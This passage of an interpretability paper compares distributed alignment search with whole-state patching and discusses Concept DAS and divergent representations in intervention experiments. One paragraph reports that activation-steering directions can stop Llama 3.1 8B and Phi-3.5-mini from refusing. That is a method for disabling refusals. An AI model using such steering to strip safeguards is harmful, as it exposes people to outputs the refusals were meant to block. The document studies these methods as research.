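Whole-state patching supports some of what Arora and colleagues concluded from DAS. They studied sentences such as "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", which can continue with "any" because of the first "No". From the DAS scores in Pythia 1B, they inferred that the model moves the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effect at the same words in the same order. But DAS gives 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" from layer 6 to layer 8, where the whole state contributes at most 0.06 T. Holding attention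 fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there. Someone who took the DAS scores at face value would conclude that the model still relies on the first word several layers after it has moved the information to later words.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence of an excess, and the published 109.8% may be due to chance. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on seven models with 22 to 28 test prompts each. Pythia 1.4B scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137% after accounting for the choice of the best layer. The range included 100% for six models and was entirely below it for the seventh. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but swapped it at every token, so training did not optimize the effect that the score measures.

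### Three steps for reporting a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the following with any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, with its uncertainty.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
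3. If the reference is not above zero and the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned swap with attention held fixed. The check takes at most five altered runs per test pair and no gradients. The table shows the check on a prompt in Qwen2.5-0.5B, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The paired prompt replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", and the answers are "great" and "terrible". The table gives all effects as multiples of T.

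| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |

By the DAS scores alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at layer 8. The whole-state scores reverse that order.

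A direction with a ratio near 1 can still be illusory, as the one in the three-unit network is. The reference can also miss information that the network spreads over three or more parts of a sentence. The experiments covered only single directions within the network, and none of the models were instruction-tuned.

A more basic limit is that the whole state is the right reference only when the intended answer is the source's answer. In the hierarchical equality example with base BBCD and source ABCC, swapping the first equality variable should make the answer true, although the source's answer is false. A correct swap must change the output more than swapping the whole state does, because the whole state also carries the source's second equality variable, which turns the answer back to false. A larger effect than the whole state's is therefore suspicious only if the two inputs differ in a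 single relevant respect.

CausalGym's agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the change of noun could explain their results by building new pairs that change only the number. Cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. But DAS is often used to separate several variables, and the check needs a different reference in those cases.

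### Matching the whole output distribution

Concept DAS changes the loss so that overshooting no longer pays. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, designed it for steering a model's behaviour. They keep the one-direction swap of DAS and train the direction to minimise

loss(d) = JS(base run after the swap, source run) + JS(source run after the swap, base run)

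JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The loss averages it over the tokens of a response. In the earlier example, a swap that raised the answer's probability to 95% would now have a higher loss than one that matched the source run's 70%. The two terms train one direction both to add a concept and to remove it.

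This loss largely solves the problem at the last state, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times T in the fourteen models. It does not solve the problem in earlier layers, because it still trains directions to match the source run's output rather than the output of patching the whole state at that site. Patching the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, but directions trained with this loss had one at 3,720 of them.

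Concept DAS has mixed results as a steering method. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, it scored 0.99 at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.89 for RePS, a method that trains on preferences, and 1.08 for prompting the model. At layer 31, Concept DAS scored 0.52 and RePS scored 0.62. These scores come from tuned steering strengths, although Bao and colleagues present freedom from hand-tuning as an advantage of Concept DAS. At the default strength, it scored between 0.12 and 0.24.

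Concept DAS improved on ordinary DAS most clearly in controlling refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods scored 100 at making the model refuse, but DAS scored 1 at stopping it from refusing, while Concept DAS scored 91. RePS scored 80 on the same task but lowered the model's result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 36 points. Concept DAS left the MMLU result almost unchanged. But in the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, Concept DAS scored only 30 at stopping refusals, compared with 84 for RePS. These scores don't establish that the model ordinarily uses the learned direction.

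### States that no input produces

A different remedy constrains the altered state instead of the output. Swapping part of a state often produces a combination of values that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a divergent representation in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a point at the right edge and the second from a point at the top gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Only a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates avoids this. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in real models after adding average differences, rebuilding states with an SAE and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS.

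Some divergence is harmless, such as a change in the null space of the next weight matrix. A later layer might also use only the sign of a quantity, so swapping a large positive value for a small positive one creates a new combination but doesn't change the answer. Whether divergence matters depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer can still invalidate a statement about the layers in between.

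In the harmful cases, the altered state activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three ReLU units that answers A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B states to a B state makes the network answer A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs, it does so only through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

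That active unit can also change later behaviour. In an extended version of the network, a separate signal triggers a third answer, C, if it exceeds 0.75, whereas without the intervention it has to exceed 1. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would miss this change.

They propose moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and report that the network then no longer answers A. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two natural A states, where the network does not answer A. The same correction would also remove the swap's effect on the other B input, even though that effect worked through the first unit, as in a natural A input.

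Their other remedy is an extra training loss. For each swap, the hypothesised algorithm determines which values the variables should have afterwards. Averaging natural states with those values gives a target h_target, and training adds

½‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)

to the DAS loss, multiplied by a constant that sets its weight. In the three-unit network with base 1 and source 5, the target is the natural state (5, 0, 5). The squared-distance term is 12 for the illusory direction, 8 for the third unit and 0 for (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which natural states vary. The loss therefore rejects the illusory direction but prefers a direction that includes the disconnected first unit to the third unit alone.

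Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on the price task. With a small weight, it reduced the divergence and left IIA about the same. They also tried a version that applies only to the swapped subspaces and replaces the DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and barely changed IIA. Alignments trained on some classes also transferred better to others, and across 30 runs, lower divergence during training correlated with higher IIA on the new classes.

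The loss uses the hypothesised algorithm to group the natural states, so a wrong hypothesis gives wrong targets. The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small remaining divergence can activate a silent unit. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, and they have shown better transfer only on artificial data.
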